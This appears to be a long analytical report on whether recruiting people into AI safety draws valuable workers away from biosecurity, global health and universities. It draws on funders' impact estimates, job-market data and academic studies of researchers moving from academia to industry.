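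In a review of its careers programme's first open call for proposals, Coefficient Giving expected each dollar to create about $5,500 of social benefit, based on estimates for about 85 percent of the recommended grants by value. It described the numbers as early and uncertain. Even if the value of the careers that recruits gave up cancelled 90 percent of that benefit, $550 per dollar would remain, so counting displaced careers would hardly affect whether the grants were worth making. It could still change how the grants ranked, for example if one programme recruited from consulting firms and another from hospitals. The review also found that applicants monitored their outcomes in very different ways, and Coefficient Giving was considering clearer standards. It would be easy to add a requirement that every grantee report each recruit's previous job.

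### Counting new entrants

BlueDot Impact credited its 2022 alignment course with about 20 recruits who would not otherwise have entered the field. It reached that number by comparing the career plans in 342 application forms with what the same people were doing two years later, according to a survey and their online profiles. When they applied, these recruits either planned a different career or had no plan.

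The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total, which is roughly £7,500 for each of the 20. If half of them gave up work as valuable as their new jobs, the course would have produced a net gain in only ten cases, at about £15,000 each. BlueDot could have begun such an estimate because its application forms recorded what people intended to do, but its published count combines "a different career" with "no plan".

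BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25 percent of its graduates land impactful roles within six months, a figure less informative to a funder than the earlier study's. The 20 people in that study were about 6 percent of the participants. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of job, but people who would have found such a role anyway probably account for a good part of the gap. BlueDot Impact has also awarded $12.6 million in grants to people who want to change careers or start projects. Those applicants presumably explain what they are leaving, so the grants could provide better evidence about displaced careers than the courses do.

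An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, used similar reasoning. It estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. This estimate also makes no deduction for what those people would have done outside AI safety.

Such studies are rare. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and ERA, found that none had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. The specialist proposed comparing narrowly admitted applicants with narrowly rejected ones, since the two groups should be very similar. Programmes already have the applicants' scores, and public profiles show much of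 what applicants did afterwards.

The proposal was meant to test whether programmes help people get AI safety jobs, but it would be at least as useful for studying the careers people give up. If most applicants who narrowly missed a place are still working in public health two years later, most of those who narrowly got in would probably have stayed there too. A survey of successful recruits cannot provide this evidence, because they can only guess what they would otherwise have done.

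The director of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers faster, and that a randomised trial would take too long and might waste the time of mentors, who choose their own fellows. The specialist pointed out that a study of past applicants would not interfere with selection. Others noted that the best recruits, who may account for most of a programme's impact, are far above the cut-off. That is a limitation when judging a programme as a whole, but it matters less to a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places.

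Measuring losses to other fields raises a further problem, because many people who narrowly miss one fellowship get into another. A comparison of applicants near the cut-off for MATS alone might show that admission made little difference to whether people left public health, even if the fellowships together had drawn most of them away. The study would have to cover several programmes at once, which would also enlarge the small sample of people near the cut-offs.

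### What funders ask of applicants

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that several large AI safety funders had turned down, argued that these funders lack formal criteria for choosing grants. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy praised the group's work on policy but doubted its political skills, and gave no scores or benchmarks. Longview Philanthropy said only that there were more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The group's head had previously helped American counties award money for homelessness services, where panels scored every application against a written list. An applicant could get up to eight points, for example, for providing as many apartments as promised.

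Open Philanthropy has published what it considers when making AI governance grants, including an applicant's theory of change, track record, judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. At the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since announced that it is closing, one manager scored each application between −5 and +5, others could add scores, and the average had to pass a threshold. A careful assessor could take displaced careers into account under either system, but applicants would have no particular reason to supply the information, and outsiders could not tell whether the assessor had used it.

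The complaint comes from someone whose organisation lost out, and it is mostly about advocacy. It also relies on what funders tell applicants, who may see only a small part of the funders' reasoning. The director of MATS says Coefficient Giving has done several detailed evaluations of the fellowship but has never published them. They may include an estimate of what fellows would otherwise have done.

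Written criteria would help with displaced careers only if they covered what people left behind. A list that gave points for every graduate in an AI safety job would reward a programme for recruiting people who should have stayed where they were. One grantmaker defended informal judgement on similar grounds, arguing that grantees tend to pursue whatever earns points. The reply was that funders can add a second criterion to correct the first. For example, a fellowship might have to report what each fellow did before, whether the old employer filled the post, and what those who dropped out are doing now.

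As of late 2026, no AI safety funder appears to have published a grant assessment that explicitly subtracts the value of recruits' work in another cause. The closest published equivalent is the adjustment for donations, which the table includes for comparison.

| Measure | What enters | What is subtracted | Value of the displaced career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected labour, to 2013 | Years of work moved by plan changes | Staff time and money spent | The standard to beat: new work must be about 20 percent better |
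| Rated plan changes, 2017 | Career changes, weighted by rating | An allowance for the person's alternative and for other influences | The person's own comparison, plus a deduction of 10 to 50 percent |
| DIPY, from 2019 | Peak career years, adjusted for impact | A discount for time | Depends on the weight given to each cause; effects on third parties left out |
| Criteria-based plan change, 2022 | New jobs and graduate courses | Cases with less than a 30 percent chance that the advice made the difference | None |
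| QARY, 2023 | Research years, weighted by relevance to AI safety | Research years expected without the programme | Often 0 or 0.1 for research; 0 for other work |
| Funder's survey, 2020 | Influences on careers, weighted by each career's expected value | Only what respondents allowed for themselves | None |
| Funder's survey, 2023 | Each person's four biggest influences | Nothing | None |
| Alignment course count, 2022 intake | 123 alumni working in AI safety | 18 already there and 85 who had planned to enter | None |
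| AI Safety Camp assessment | Participants who became researchers | Those who would have joined the field anyway | None |
| Donations raised, 2023–24 | Money given to charities | Gifts that donors would have made anyway, and a reduction for less effective charities | The donor's likely alternative gift |

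## Whether global health and biosecurity miss the people who leave

A funder who wants to value the work a recruit leaves behind has to know how many people could take it over and how much the old field loses until someone does. Biosecurity and global health differ widely on both. Only a small group works on the worst possible pandemics, so a few departures could set the effort back. Health care employs tens of millions of people worldwide, but AI safety organisations compete with global health mainly for a far smaller number of researchers, grantmakers and charity founders.

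### How few people work on the worst pandemics

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that fewer than 100 people work full time on strategies for the worst biological catastrophes. Chris Bakerlee, who is on Snyder-Beattie's team, counts about 160 people in *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk* who work full time to reduce existential risk from biology, meaning the risk of human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Biosecurity more broadly, including ordinary outbreak control and laboratory safety, employs many more.

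Only about ten people work full time on mirror life, one of the threats that most worries this group. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in every known organism. Nobody has made any, but the immune systems of people, animals and plants would probably fail to recognise them. Snyder-Beattie used to estimate a 1 to 2 percent chance that they would cause human extinction. He now puts it at perhaps 0.25 percent, largely because most of the scientists who had hoped to build them turned against the idea. If that is roughly right, a small number of people removed about a percentage point of extinction risk. But these estimates are one funder's judgement about work he supports, and no event has tested them.

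Much of the remaining work is practical. The four parts of Snyder-Beattie's plan are protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medical treatments. His team thinks it could at least halve the risk. Bakerlee lists ten projects that need people to run them. One is to write instructions for turning a bedroom into a cleanroom with household materials. Colleagues using tape and towels have already reduced the hardest-to-filter particles about thirtyfold, but the goal is a thousandfold. Another project is to test continually whether companies that sell synthetic DNA would stop a dangerous order, which almost nobody does full time. A project like this might stop if the person running it left for AI safety.

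### Cotra's case for switching to biosecurity

In October 2025, Snyder-Beattie's colleague Ajeya Cotra argued in *Ajeya's Quick takes* that a number of generalists in AI safety and policy (people good at operations, writing, conceptual research and getting things done) should probably move the other way, into biosecurity. She put existential risk at about 20 to 30 percent from AI and 1 to 3 percent from biology, so she thought AI was much more important overall. But she thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had more straightforward work that could remove a large part of the risk.

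A simple model shows how the smaller problem can offer more to the next worker. Suppose that each doubling of a field's staff removes a share k of the risk it works on. One more worker then removes about

risk removed = 1.44 × k × R / N

where R is the size of the risk and N is the number of people already working on it. (The 1.44 converts doublings into single workers.) Take the middle of Cotra's ranges, 25 percent for AI and 2 percent for biology, with 1,100 people in AI safety and 160 in biosecurity. If k is 5 percent in both fields, as Hazem assumed for AI research, the next AI safety worker lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 16 in a million and the next biosecurity worker by about 9 in a million.

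The risk from AI is more than twelve times as large, but the next person in AI safety removes less than twice as much risk. Neglect makes up most of the difference without quite closing the gap. The result also changes a good deal with the inputs, even if k stays the same in both fields:

| AI risk | AI safety workers | Biological risk | Biosecurity workers | Value of the next biosecurity worker, relative to AI safety |
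|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,100 | 2% | 160 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 1,100 | 2% | 100 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 2,000 | 2% | 160 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1,100 | 3% | 160 | 1.03 |
| 30% | 1,100 | 1% | 160 | 0.23 |

So Cotra's conclusion depends heavily on her claim that biosecurity has more straightforward work. If doubling the staff would remove 10 percent of the biological risk instead of 5, the next biosecurity worker would remove 18 in a million, more than the next AI safety worker. That is plausible for generalists, who can organise a stockpile of masks but can't do much technical AI research. It is less plausible for machine-learning researchers, whom Cotra didn't ask to switch.

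By the same figures, someone who moves from biosecurity to AI safety gains 16 and gives up 9. The deduction is therefore 55 percent if nobody replaces them and nobody else would have taken the new job, which is above Todd's range of 10 to 50 percent. With the higher value of k for biosecurity, they give up 18 to gain 16, so the move does harm.

But biosecurity's advantage wouldn't last long if people acted on it. With k at 10 percent, the advantage disappears once biosecurity has about 176 workers, so the argument justifies only about 16 more people. If a doubling would remove a quarter of the biological risk, the advantage lasts until there are 440 workers, which justifies 280 more. Another writer who made a similar case suggested only that the next three to five undecided entrepreneurial people should choose biosecurity.

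Cotra's post drew two main objections. One came from Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, who pointed out that comparing the two risks leaves out other reasons to work on AI, such as preventing a few people from using it to seize power. Cotra agreed that anyone well suited to that work has a stronger reason to stay, but said most generalists in AI safety work on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, which can fairly be compared with biosecurity.

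The philosopher David Thorstad saw little evidence for the biological risk itself, and had found it very hard to get anyone to say what they were worried about. Snyder-Beattie replied with the example of mirror life. If the true risk were 0.1 percent, the next biosecurity worker would remove less than one in two million of it on the first set of assumptions. A departure would then hardly matter for human survival, though it could still matter for ordinary pandemics. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of about a 50 percent chance of another pandemic at least as bad as COVID within 25 years.

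Cotra said biosecurity was not her area and that she partly relied on others to estimate the size of the risk. She was therefore repeating Snyder-Beattie's estimate, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

### Who could take over in biosecurity

Thorstad's difficulty is common. People in biosecurity often keep quiet about the threats that worry them most because a detailed description could help an attacker. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the risk and for newcomers to learn what the field needs, and some people in the field blame it for the field's slow growth. It hinders defensive projects less, since someone can stockpile respirators without knowing how to build a pathogen.

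Newcomers also complain that there are few ways into the field. One student who wanted to work in biosecurity found that a leading fellowship required a master's degree, doctoral study or three years of professional experience, and another required a graduate degree or enrolment in a doctorate. Small organisations seemed too busy to train anyone. They preferred former congressional staff, recent microbiology PhDs and engineers from companies such as Google, who could contribute immediately.

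Someone from the 80,000 Hours job board replied that it had listed 287 biosecurity roles in 2025. Of these, 44 were entry-level, 100 were open to people with one to four years of experience, 133 required at least five years, and ten covered several levels. So half the roles were open to people with less than five years' experience, which is more than the student's account suggests, though only 15 percent suited someone straight out of university.

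The count covers job advertisements, not the people hired. Experienced applicants may have won many of the junior posts, and the student said plenty of junior listings also asked for a PhD or a master's. The advertised roles also outnumbered the people in Bakerlee's count, so many of them were presumably in biosecurity in the wider sense.

These figures suggest that biosecurity could replace a junior person fairly easily, since more students want to enter the field than it can take. Someone who runs a project would be harder to replace, but the replacement could come from outside biology. Bakerlee says that a lack of biology training rarely holds projects back, and that the field is mainly short of committed people with sound judgement who get things done. An experienced logistics manager, for example, might be able to take over a mask stockpile after a few weeks of reading.

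Even so, hiring can be hard below the senior level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, offered a significant bonus to anyone who referred a suitable bioinformatics engineer, though the post required only two years of professional experience.

Biosecurity and AI safety organisations want many of the same generalists, so biosecurity probably loses more people because they never join than because they leave. None of the published fellowship biographies described an earlier career in biosecurity. A capable operations manager who hears about AI safety first and takes a job there doesn't appear in any count of departures. Yet on Cotra's view, that manager might have done more good by running one of Bakerlee's projects.

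The number of ways into biosecurity is growing. Pivotal has launched a biodefence fellowship for a cohort of at least 20, BlueDot Impact has relaunched its biosecurity course, and Snyder-Beattie's team funds people who want to move into the field. If k is 10 percent, a single cohort of 20 who all stayed would remove biosecurity's advantage over AI safety, but if k is 25 percent, the field could take in a dozen such cohorts and keep that advantage.

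### Biodefence as a response to AI

Some people who seem to move between the two fields are still working on the same problem. AI systems could help someone with little training to make a biological weapon, and Bakerlee's list includes testing whether AI companies' safeguards would prevent this and showing policymakers what the systems can do. If a virologist leaves a laboratory to test safeguards at an AI company, a funder should ask which job does more to prevent an attack, and count the new job's contribution to biosecurity against the loss of the old one.

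Because of this overlap, Cotra's figures also somewhat understate the value of biodefence. She thought that the 1 to 3 percent included attacks and accidents in which people use AI to design pathogens, but excluded an AI releasing one to take power. Masks and clean buildings would help against that too, and Snyder-Beattie argues that good defences might even deter such an AI from using biological weapons. An engineer who leaves pathogen detection for research on how language models work may therefore take something away from AI safety as well as from biosecurity.

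### Two labour markets in global health

When a health worker moves to AI safety, the loss is usually small compared with the gain that supporters of AI safety expect. A city hospital can usually find another doctor, though a rural clinic may not. The loss is also comparatively small for the two doctors who moved to AI risk, unless their public-health work was unusually hard to hand over.

Researchers and grantmakers are harder to replace. GiveWell recommends charities to donors and makes its own grants, mostly in global health. Its job advertisement *Senior Recruiter, Research* reports that fewer than one in a thousand applicants for senior research roles receive an offer. MATS made offers to about one in twenty applicants. GiveWell also says that its successful researchers have included economists, management consultants, medical doctors and primate biologists, who share quantitative skills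 that CVs don't reliably show.

This low offer rate partly reflects how many unsuitable people apply, so it doesn't prove that good researchers are scarce. GiveWell also admits that it may be losing good candidates in its own hiring process, and says it would rather hold out for the right person than settle for someone who is "mostly right". If one of its senior researchers left, the post might stay empty for months, either because good candidates are scarce or because the process is too strict.

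GiveWell's need for staff is growing quickly. GiveWell directed more than $400 million in 2025 and expected its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. In March 2026 it was looking for two senior recruiters for research and a third for its other departments. Later that year it advertised for someone to decide which new areas it should fund, and noted that its typical senior hire has an advanced quantitative degree and five to ten years of experience. AI safety organisations also want to hire people with that background.

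The loss from a gap could be large because these researchers influence so much money. Suppose one of them guides $20 million of grants a year, and the grants do 5 percent more good than they would under the next-best person. Losing that researcher is then like losing $1 million a year in donations. GiveWell estimates that the $2.6 billion it has directed since 2007 will save more than 340,000 lives, or about one for every $7,600. At that rate, $1 million would save roughly 130 lives. The $1 million is about a fifth of the $5.1 million a year at which Hazem valued a safety researcher.

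The 5 percent is a guess, and the deduction is proportional to it. If the researcher improves the grants by 1 percent, the deduction is 4 percent of Hazem's figure. If the improvement is 25 percent, the deduction is nearly all of it, and the move achieves almost nothing. A funder who recruits from GiveWell should therefore try to find out how good the next researcher would be, which matters much less when recruiting a hospital doctor.

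Founders are another small group. Charity Entrepreneurship's Incubation Program trains people for two months to start charities in global health and some other areas, and gives them an idea and initial funding. It has helped more than 70 people launch over 40 charities since 2018, which is about nine founders a year. If AI safety attracted two of them each year, the programme would lose more than a fifth of its founders.

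Charity Entrepreneurship's *Specialist Founder Track* sought founders with the right background for two projects in 2026, one to improve foreign aid and one to reduce salt intake. It planned to launch them only if it found such people. If the best candidate for the salt project joins an AI policy fellowship instead, the salt charity may never exist, and no health employer will record a vacancy.

Other ideas go unused for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Ambitious Impact (2026), which runs the incubation programme, explains in *CEIP Sept 2026* that participants leave some ideas unpicked in every round. This doesn't necessarily mean they lack interest. High blood pressure, for example, mostly affects older adults in middle-income countries and gets little attention. An unused idea is therefore only weak evidence that the programme lacks founders.

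AI safety funders want founders. In one update, Coefficient Giving announced a $165 million fund to help poorer countries run their own health systems after foreign aid cuts, and invited people to found organisations to solve neglected AI safety problems. Someone who has built a health charity from nothing could be a good candidate for either.

### The 2025 aid cuts

Cuts in foreign aid probably made some departures less harmful to global health. The United States dismantled USAID in 2025, and many experienced people lost their jobs. If one of them joined an AI safety fellowship, the loss to global health depends on what they would have done instead, which might have been another health job or months of looking for one. Others who lost their jobs may also be available to fill the posts that people leave.

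However, an aid worker whose programme has closed can't necessarily do GiveWell's research. In March 2026, about a year after the cuts began, GiveWell still described senior researchers as hard to find. It gave no earlier offer rate for comparison, so hiring may have become somewhat easier.

The cuts may also have made some remaining jobs more valuable. GiveWell has paid to continue health care and malnutrition treatment in northern Cameroon after the programmes lost aid money, and has helped governments adapt to the cuts. Someone who can keep such a programme running may do more good now than before the cuts, when other donors might have stepped in. A funder therefore shouldn't assume that everyone in global health has become easy to replace.

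### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

Global health can also lose people before any employer meets them, if the organisations that used to send them there stop doing so. In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to put its new effort into helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gave as its main reasons that AGI could plausibly arrive within the next decade and that people still had a chance to influence it before laws and norms were in place. 80,000 Hours would keep its old articles online but do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI.

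It acknowledged that other causes "will be more neglected" as a result. It hoped that others would fill the gap, for example with a new organisation for careers in biosecurity or nuclear security. The head of its advising team later said that advisers would still talk to people interested in any of its top problems, but would apply a higher bar to applicants who weren't mainly interested in AI.

One critic, Rocky, replied that newer, smaller projects couldn't replace 80,000 Hours in the short term, because it had spent thirteen years building its reputation, advice and search rankings. Rocky wanted it to continue its old work and launch the AI project under another name. 80,000 Hours answered that it had considered a separate website and might still create one, but had to decide how to use the staff and website it already had. It thought the costs were smaller than Rocky feared, partly because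 its career guide would still help people compare causes for themselves.

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours went further. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would no longer list mid-career or senior roles in global health, animal welfare or climate change, because the organisation believed experienced people would do significantly more good in jobs that deal with advanced AI. The board would still list roles in biosecurity and nuclear security, because both remain important as AI becomes more powerful.

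80,000 Hours would also keep listing junior global health roles on its job board, partly because it hopes that people who take them will learn skills they can later use in work on AI. A health charity that hires through the board may therefore spend two years training someone whose adviser hopes they will leave. The charity still gets two years of work, and 80,000 Hours argues that it is better off than if the board dropped the role. But the charity would also like to keep its best junior staff until they can run programmes, when they become hard to replace.

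80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* describes a survey of 91 organisations that hire through its job board. The survey found about 181 new placements. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21 percent of the top candidates. A health charity that relied on the board to the same extent could lose a fifth of its best candidates for senior posts.

That is probably too pessimistic. Many of those candidates would hear about the job elsewhere, and the survey results don't separate health charities from AI organisations. Since the change of strategy in 2025, only 8 percent of the board's users had clicked mainly on roles unrelated to advanced AI, and another 4 percent had clicked on a balance of AI and other roles. If placements followed the same pattern, about 14 to 22 of the 181 would have had a serious interest in other causes, and some of those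 would have taken junior roles that the board still lists.

The 8 percent is partly a result of the earlier change, because people who want to work on malaria have less reason to visit a site that recommends working on AI. Over time, 80,000 Hours could lose nearly all of that audience and see little change in its figures. Global health organizations would then lack people who had never appeared in anyone's records.

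Most of the effort to fill the gap has so far come from existing organisations. 80,000 Hours now sends users to Probably Good, which gives career advice across many causes, as well as to Animal Advocacy Careers and the EA Opportunity Board. It says it has been coordinating with them so that employers don't lose support. In biosecurity, the new efforts are mostly fellowships and a community hub in Cambridge. These may help the field more than general career advice would, since biosecurity organisations mainly need people who are ready to run a project.

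### Changes in what people want to work on

Surveys of the effective altruism movement show that interest in global health was falling well before 2025. In a survey analysed in 2019 by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 42 percent of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57 percent had moved away from global poverty and 54 percent towards the long-term future or catastrophic risks. So about 24 percent of all respondents had once put global poverty first and no longer did.

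By 2024, AI and global health had about equal support, with about 70 percent of the roughly 1,850 survey respondents rating each a top or near-top priority. Biosecurity was close behind, but only 15 percent called it their top priority, compared with 35 percent for AI and 30 percent for global health. Biosecurity's average rating had fallen since 2022, while AI's had risen.

The most committed members were less interested in global health. Highly engaged respondents said they would give about 30 percent of the movement's resources to causes that help people in the near term, compared with about 46 percent among other respondents. Highly engaged people are probably more willing to change careers for a cause, so recruiting from the movement into global health may be harder than the cause's overall popularity suggests.

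But someone who changes their favourite cause may keep the same job, and may never have worked on the old cause. Averages can also shift when members join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. A better measure would be fairly easy to get for biosecurity. The field has only about 160 people, so Coefficient Giving could ask every employer which staff left last year, where they went and who does their work now.

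## Whether universities and governments lose by the moves

There is much better evidence about AI researchers who leave universities than about people who leave global health or biosecurity. Most of it is about moves to companies, though, and AI safety organisations can account for only a small part of the moves economists have studied. Programmes that bring AI specialists into government publish how many people they place, but figures for officials who leave to work on AI elsewhere are scarce.

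### What a departing academic takes away

A machine-learning professor does research, teaches courses, supervises doctoral students and can criticise AI companies without depending on one for a salary. A professor's departure takes away some of each, and economists have measured the loss of research better than the other losses.

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked published papers to American employment records for 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. Because people who change jobs may differ from people who stay, they compared researchers who left academia with others of the same age and field who moved between universities. Three years later, the leavers' publications had fallen by 64 percent relative to the other group, their patents had risen more than sixfold, and their pay was 63 percent higher.

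A researcher who leaves may well do as much research as before but publish less of it. An AI safety organisation that publishes its findings would keep more of the work in the open than a technology company would. We can't test this with the figures from Akcigit and colleagues, because they count every employer outside higher education as industry, which puts a researcher at a safety non-profit in the same group as one who works on advertising at a large company. The moves they studied also took place between 2004 and 2018, when very few people worked on AI safety.

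*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) followed about 60,700 AI researchers, of whom roughly 8 percent moved from academia to industry. Other researchers cited the movers' work more at first, but the gain faded. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) reports that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move, and that their later work tended to be less novel and less influential. Some of that decline may be regression to the mean, since a researcher hired for an exceptional paper will usually follow it with a less exceptional one, wherever they work.

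The people who leave are far from typical. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than those ten years in with average citations. If AI safety programmes attract the same sort of person, a funder who assumes the lost work is of average value for the field will underestimate the loss.

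The effect on teaching is harder to measure, but Gofman and Jin (2022) measured it in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*. They searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities and identified 211 who had left fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded start-ups. Only one left in 2004, but 40 left in each of 2017 and 2018. They then counted the AI start-ups founded by people who graduated from any of 84 universities between 2010 and 2018.

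Universities that lost more tenured AI professors later produced fewer AI founders. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures four to six years before a class graduated was associated with nearly 5 percent fewer AI founders in that class. The founders' companies also raised 20 percent less early funding, or about $1.7 million. Departures in the last three years before graduation had no significant effect, which fits the idea that students who had met the professor had already learned something by the time the professor left. Start-ups in other areas of information technology weren't harmed, so a general decline at the university is an unlikely explanation.

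The effect on the number of founders is small. The average university in the study produced about two AI founders every three years, so a fall of 5 percent is one founder fewer every 30 years. A funder that worries about AI might not regret having fewer start-ups, but they matter here as a sign that students learned less, which would presumably also affect those who went on to work in medicine or AI safety. Gofman and Jin found no evidence that the affected universities attracted weaker doctoral students.

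Departures of untenured professors had no significant effect on founders or funding. AI safety fellowships recruit mostly students and early-career researchers, so the loss that Gofman and Jin measured applies to few fellows. The loss would apply to a tenured professor who leaves to lead a safety team.

A professor who leaves also stops supervising doctoral students. The median computing department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor, according to *Doctoral Programs*, part of an annual survey by the Computing Research Association. At that rate, a professor who leaves ten years before retirement would have supervised four or five more graduates. The department doesn't lose all of them, because colleagues take over some students and a replacement will recruit others.

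Independence may be the hardest thing to replace. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that Google and Anthropic hired three leading economists who study AI's effect on jobs, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, between May and July 2026. They will now produce research for decision-makers in government and business, and some observers worry that a company's backing will influence how they do it. An academic who joins a safety non-profit avoids that conflict of interest, but the non-profit may get most of its money from one foundation, and its staff don't have tenure.

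### How many leave and who replaces them

Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers who leave each year rose from 2.2 percent at the start of the 2010s to 3.4 percent in the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4 to 6.6 percent. Around 70 percent of those who left had not returned within five years. By 2019, 68 percent of AI researchers worked in industry, up from 48 percent in 2001.

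Figures for professors alone are much less dramatic. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* covers 267 faculty who left computing departments in the 2025 survey. Of these, 105 retired, 101 moved to another university and only 20 took a job outside academia. The departments surveyed had roughly 3,600 tenure-track professors, so even if all 20 were tenure-track, about 0.6 percent left academia for other work.

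The two sets of figures are compatible. The CRA survey covers all of computing, where companies compete less for staff than in AI. Akcigit and colleagues also include doctoral students, adjuncts and anyone else at a university who has published a paper. Those people have less secure jobs, leave more often and far outnumber professors in AI safety fellowships.

Jurowetzki and colleagues found people moving in both directions between universities and industry, with industry gaining on balance. In the 2025 survey, computing departments hired 55 people from industry, nearly three times the number of faculty they lost to it. But most of the 55 took teaching posts or other jobs off the tenure track, so they didn't directly replace the research professors who had left.

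How much a university loses depends on whether it has too few posts or too few candidates. According to a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, described in Inside Higher Ed, AI experts were still interested in academic careers, but universities had not created posts quickly enough to keep up with student demand. This challenged the usual explanation for the shortage of AI professors, which draws on cases such as Uber's hiring of 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre in 2015. If the report is right, a professor who leaves makes room for someone who wanted an academic job and couldn't get one.

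The 2025 figures support this only in part. Departments filled 78 percent of the assistant professorships they advertised, 72 percent of the full professorships and 57 percent of the associate professorships. The main reason a post stayed empty was that candidates turned down the offer in 46 percent of cases, and that the department found nobody suitable in 21 percent. So good candidates exist, but many prefer to go elsewhere. If every yearly search had the same chance of success, a department would need on average about 1.3 searches to replace an assistant professor and 1.8 to replace an associate professor.

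The replacement often leaves a gap at another university. When departments reported where new hires came from, 37 percent were from another university. If that proportion holds at every step, one departure opens about 1.6 posts before the displacement chain reaches a new PhD, a postdoctoral researcher or someone from industry. Most chains are therefore short and end with a person who has just finished training. That person may be much less experienced than the professor who left, but universities produce many such people. The number of computing doctorates reached a record in 2025, 16 percent above the year before.

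Doctoral students are much easier to replace before they start than after. Computing departments in the survey received about 47,000 doctoral applications and accepted about 6,000. If one applicant chooses a safety fellowship instead, the department can offer the place to another. But a supervisor whose student drops out in the fourth year loses someone who knows the project, and nobody can take over a half-finished thesis.

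### What recruits would otherwise have done

Most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada leave universities anyway. In 2024, 63 percent went to industry, 32 percent to academia and 2 percent to government, according to CRA survey data in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026).

The trend before then had favoured universities. The number of new AI PhDs going into academia rose from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, while the number going to industry rose only from 280 to 288. Stanford HAI describes this as the reversal of a decade-long trend, but the reversal may already have ended. Across computing as a whole, industry's share of new PhDs fell to 55 percent in 2024. In 2025 it rose again to 61 percent, while academia's share fell from 40 to 33 percent. These newer figures don't separate AI from other specialties.

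Suppose an AI safety programme recruits 100 people who have just finished a doctorate in AI and are typical of their year. About 32 of them would have gone into academia. If 6.6 percent of those remaining had left each year, the 32 would have spent an average of 7.5 of the next ten years there. Universities would lose about 240 years of work over the decade, compared with 1,000 if every recruit would have been an academic for all ten years. The real figure could be higher, because people who care about AI safety may be less attracted by company salaries than their classmates are, and because some people who leave academia return.

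The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many people universities as a whole lose to the programmes. MATS offered about 120 places for summer 2026. If a fifth of participants have doctorates, as in its early years, and a third of those with doctorates would otherwise have become academics, universities lose about eight people per cohort. That is few compared with the 288 new AI PhDs who joined industry in 2024.

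However, the same calculation gives about 130 people when applied to all 2,000 research fellows whom Kairos and Constellation expect in 2026, nearly as many as the 145 new AI PhDs who entered academia. This is an upper limit, and probably far too high, because fellows come from many countries and fields, some take part in several programmes, and a fellowship of a few months doesn't stop anyone from returning to a university. But funders can't dismiss the effect on universities just because companies hire many more people. That hiring leaves few new researchers in academia, so a fairly small programme could draw away a noticeable share of them.

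A university loses nothing when AI safety recruits someone who already works for a company. Industry employed about 18,000 of the AI researchers in Akcigit and colleagues' data after 2010, up from 7,500 in the decade before. Many engineers who join safety programmes come from the same companies. A university could gain if someone left a company to do safety research on its campus.

Some grants keep people in academia. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, supports doctoral students who stay at their universities. A funder could also top up an academic's salary. Between 2011 and 2021, the average male AI researcher earned about $93,000 in academia and $158,000 in industry, in 2015 dollars, so a grant of $65,000 a year would have closed the gap. No grant of ordinary size could close it for the best-paid 1 percent, who by 2021 earned about $1.9 million in industry and $392,000 in academia.

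Universities as a whole clearly lose AI researchers to industry. AI safety programmes probably add a little to that loss, mainly among people who have recently finished a degree. But nobody has compared the number of people these programmes draw out of universities with the number safety grants keep there, so it is uncertain whether the programmes' net effect is a loss or a gain.

### Safety research that universities already do

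The models that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023 often put the value of ordinary academic research at or near zero. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post by a doctoral student, argues that ordinary research contributes a good deal. Many academics work, for their own reasons, on problems such as making systems robust or understanding what goes on inside them, and some of the results will also help to control much more advanced AI.

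The post estimates the relevant share of academic AI research with this formula:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of research that aims to make AI more capable, and CS is the part of C that also helps make present systems safe. S is the share that deals directly with the safety of present systems, and SL is the part of S that carries over to advanced AI.

If, for example, C is 80 percent, CS is 5 percent, S is 6 percent and SL is 10 percent, the relevant share is (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.06 × 0.1), or 1 percent. The author estimates that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. One percent of 90,000 is equivalent to 900 people working full time. The author assumes that a unit of this work is 80 percent less useful than work aimed directly at advanced AI, which reduces the 900 to 180. A review of dedicated safety research in 2019 covered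 about 110 researchers, so on these assumptions the universities' incidental contribution was larger.

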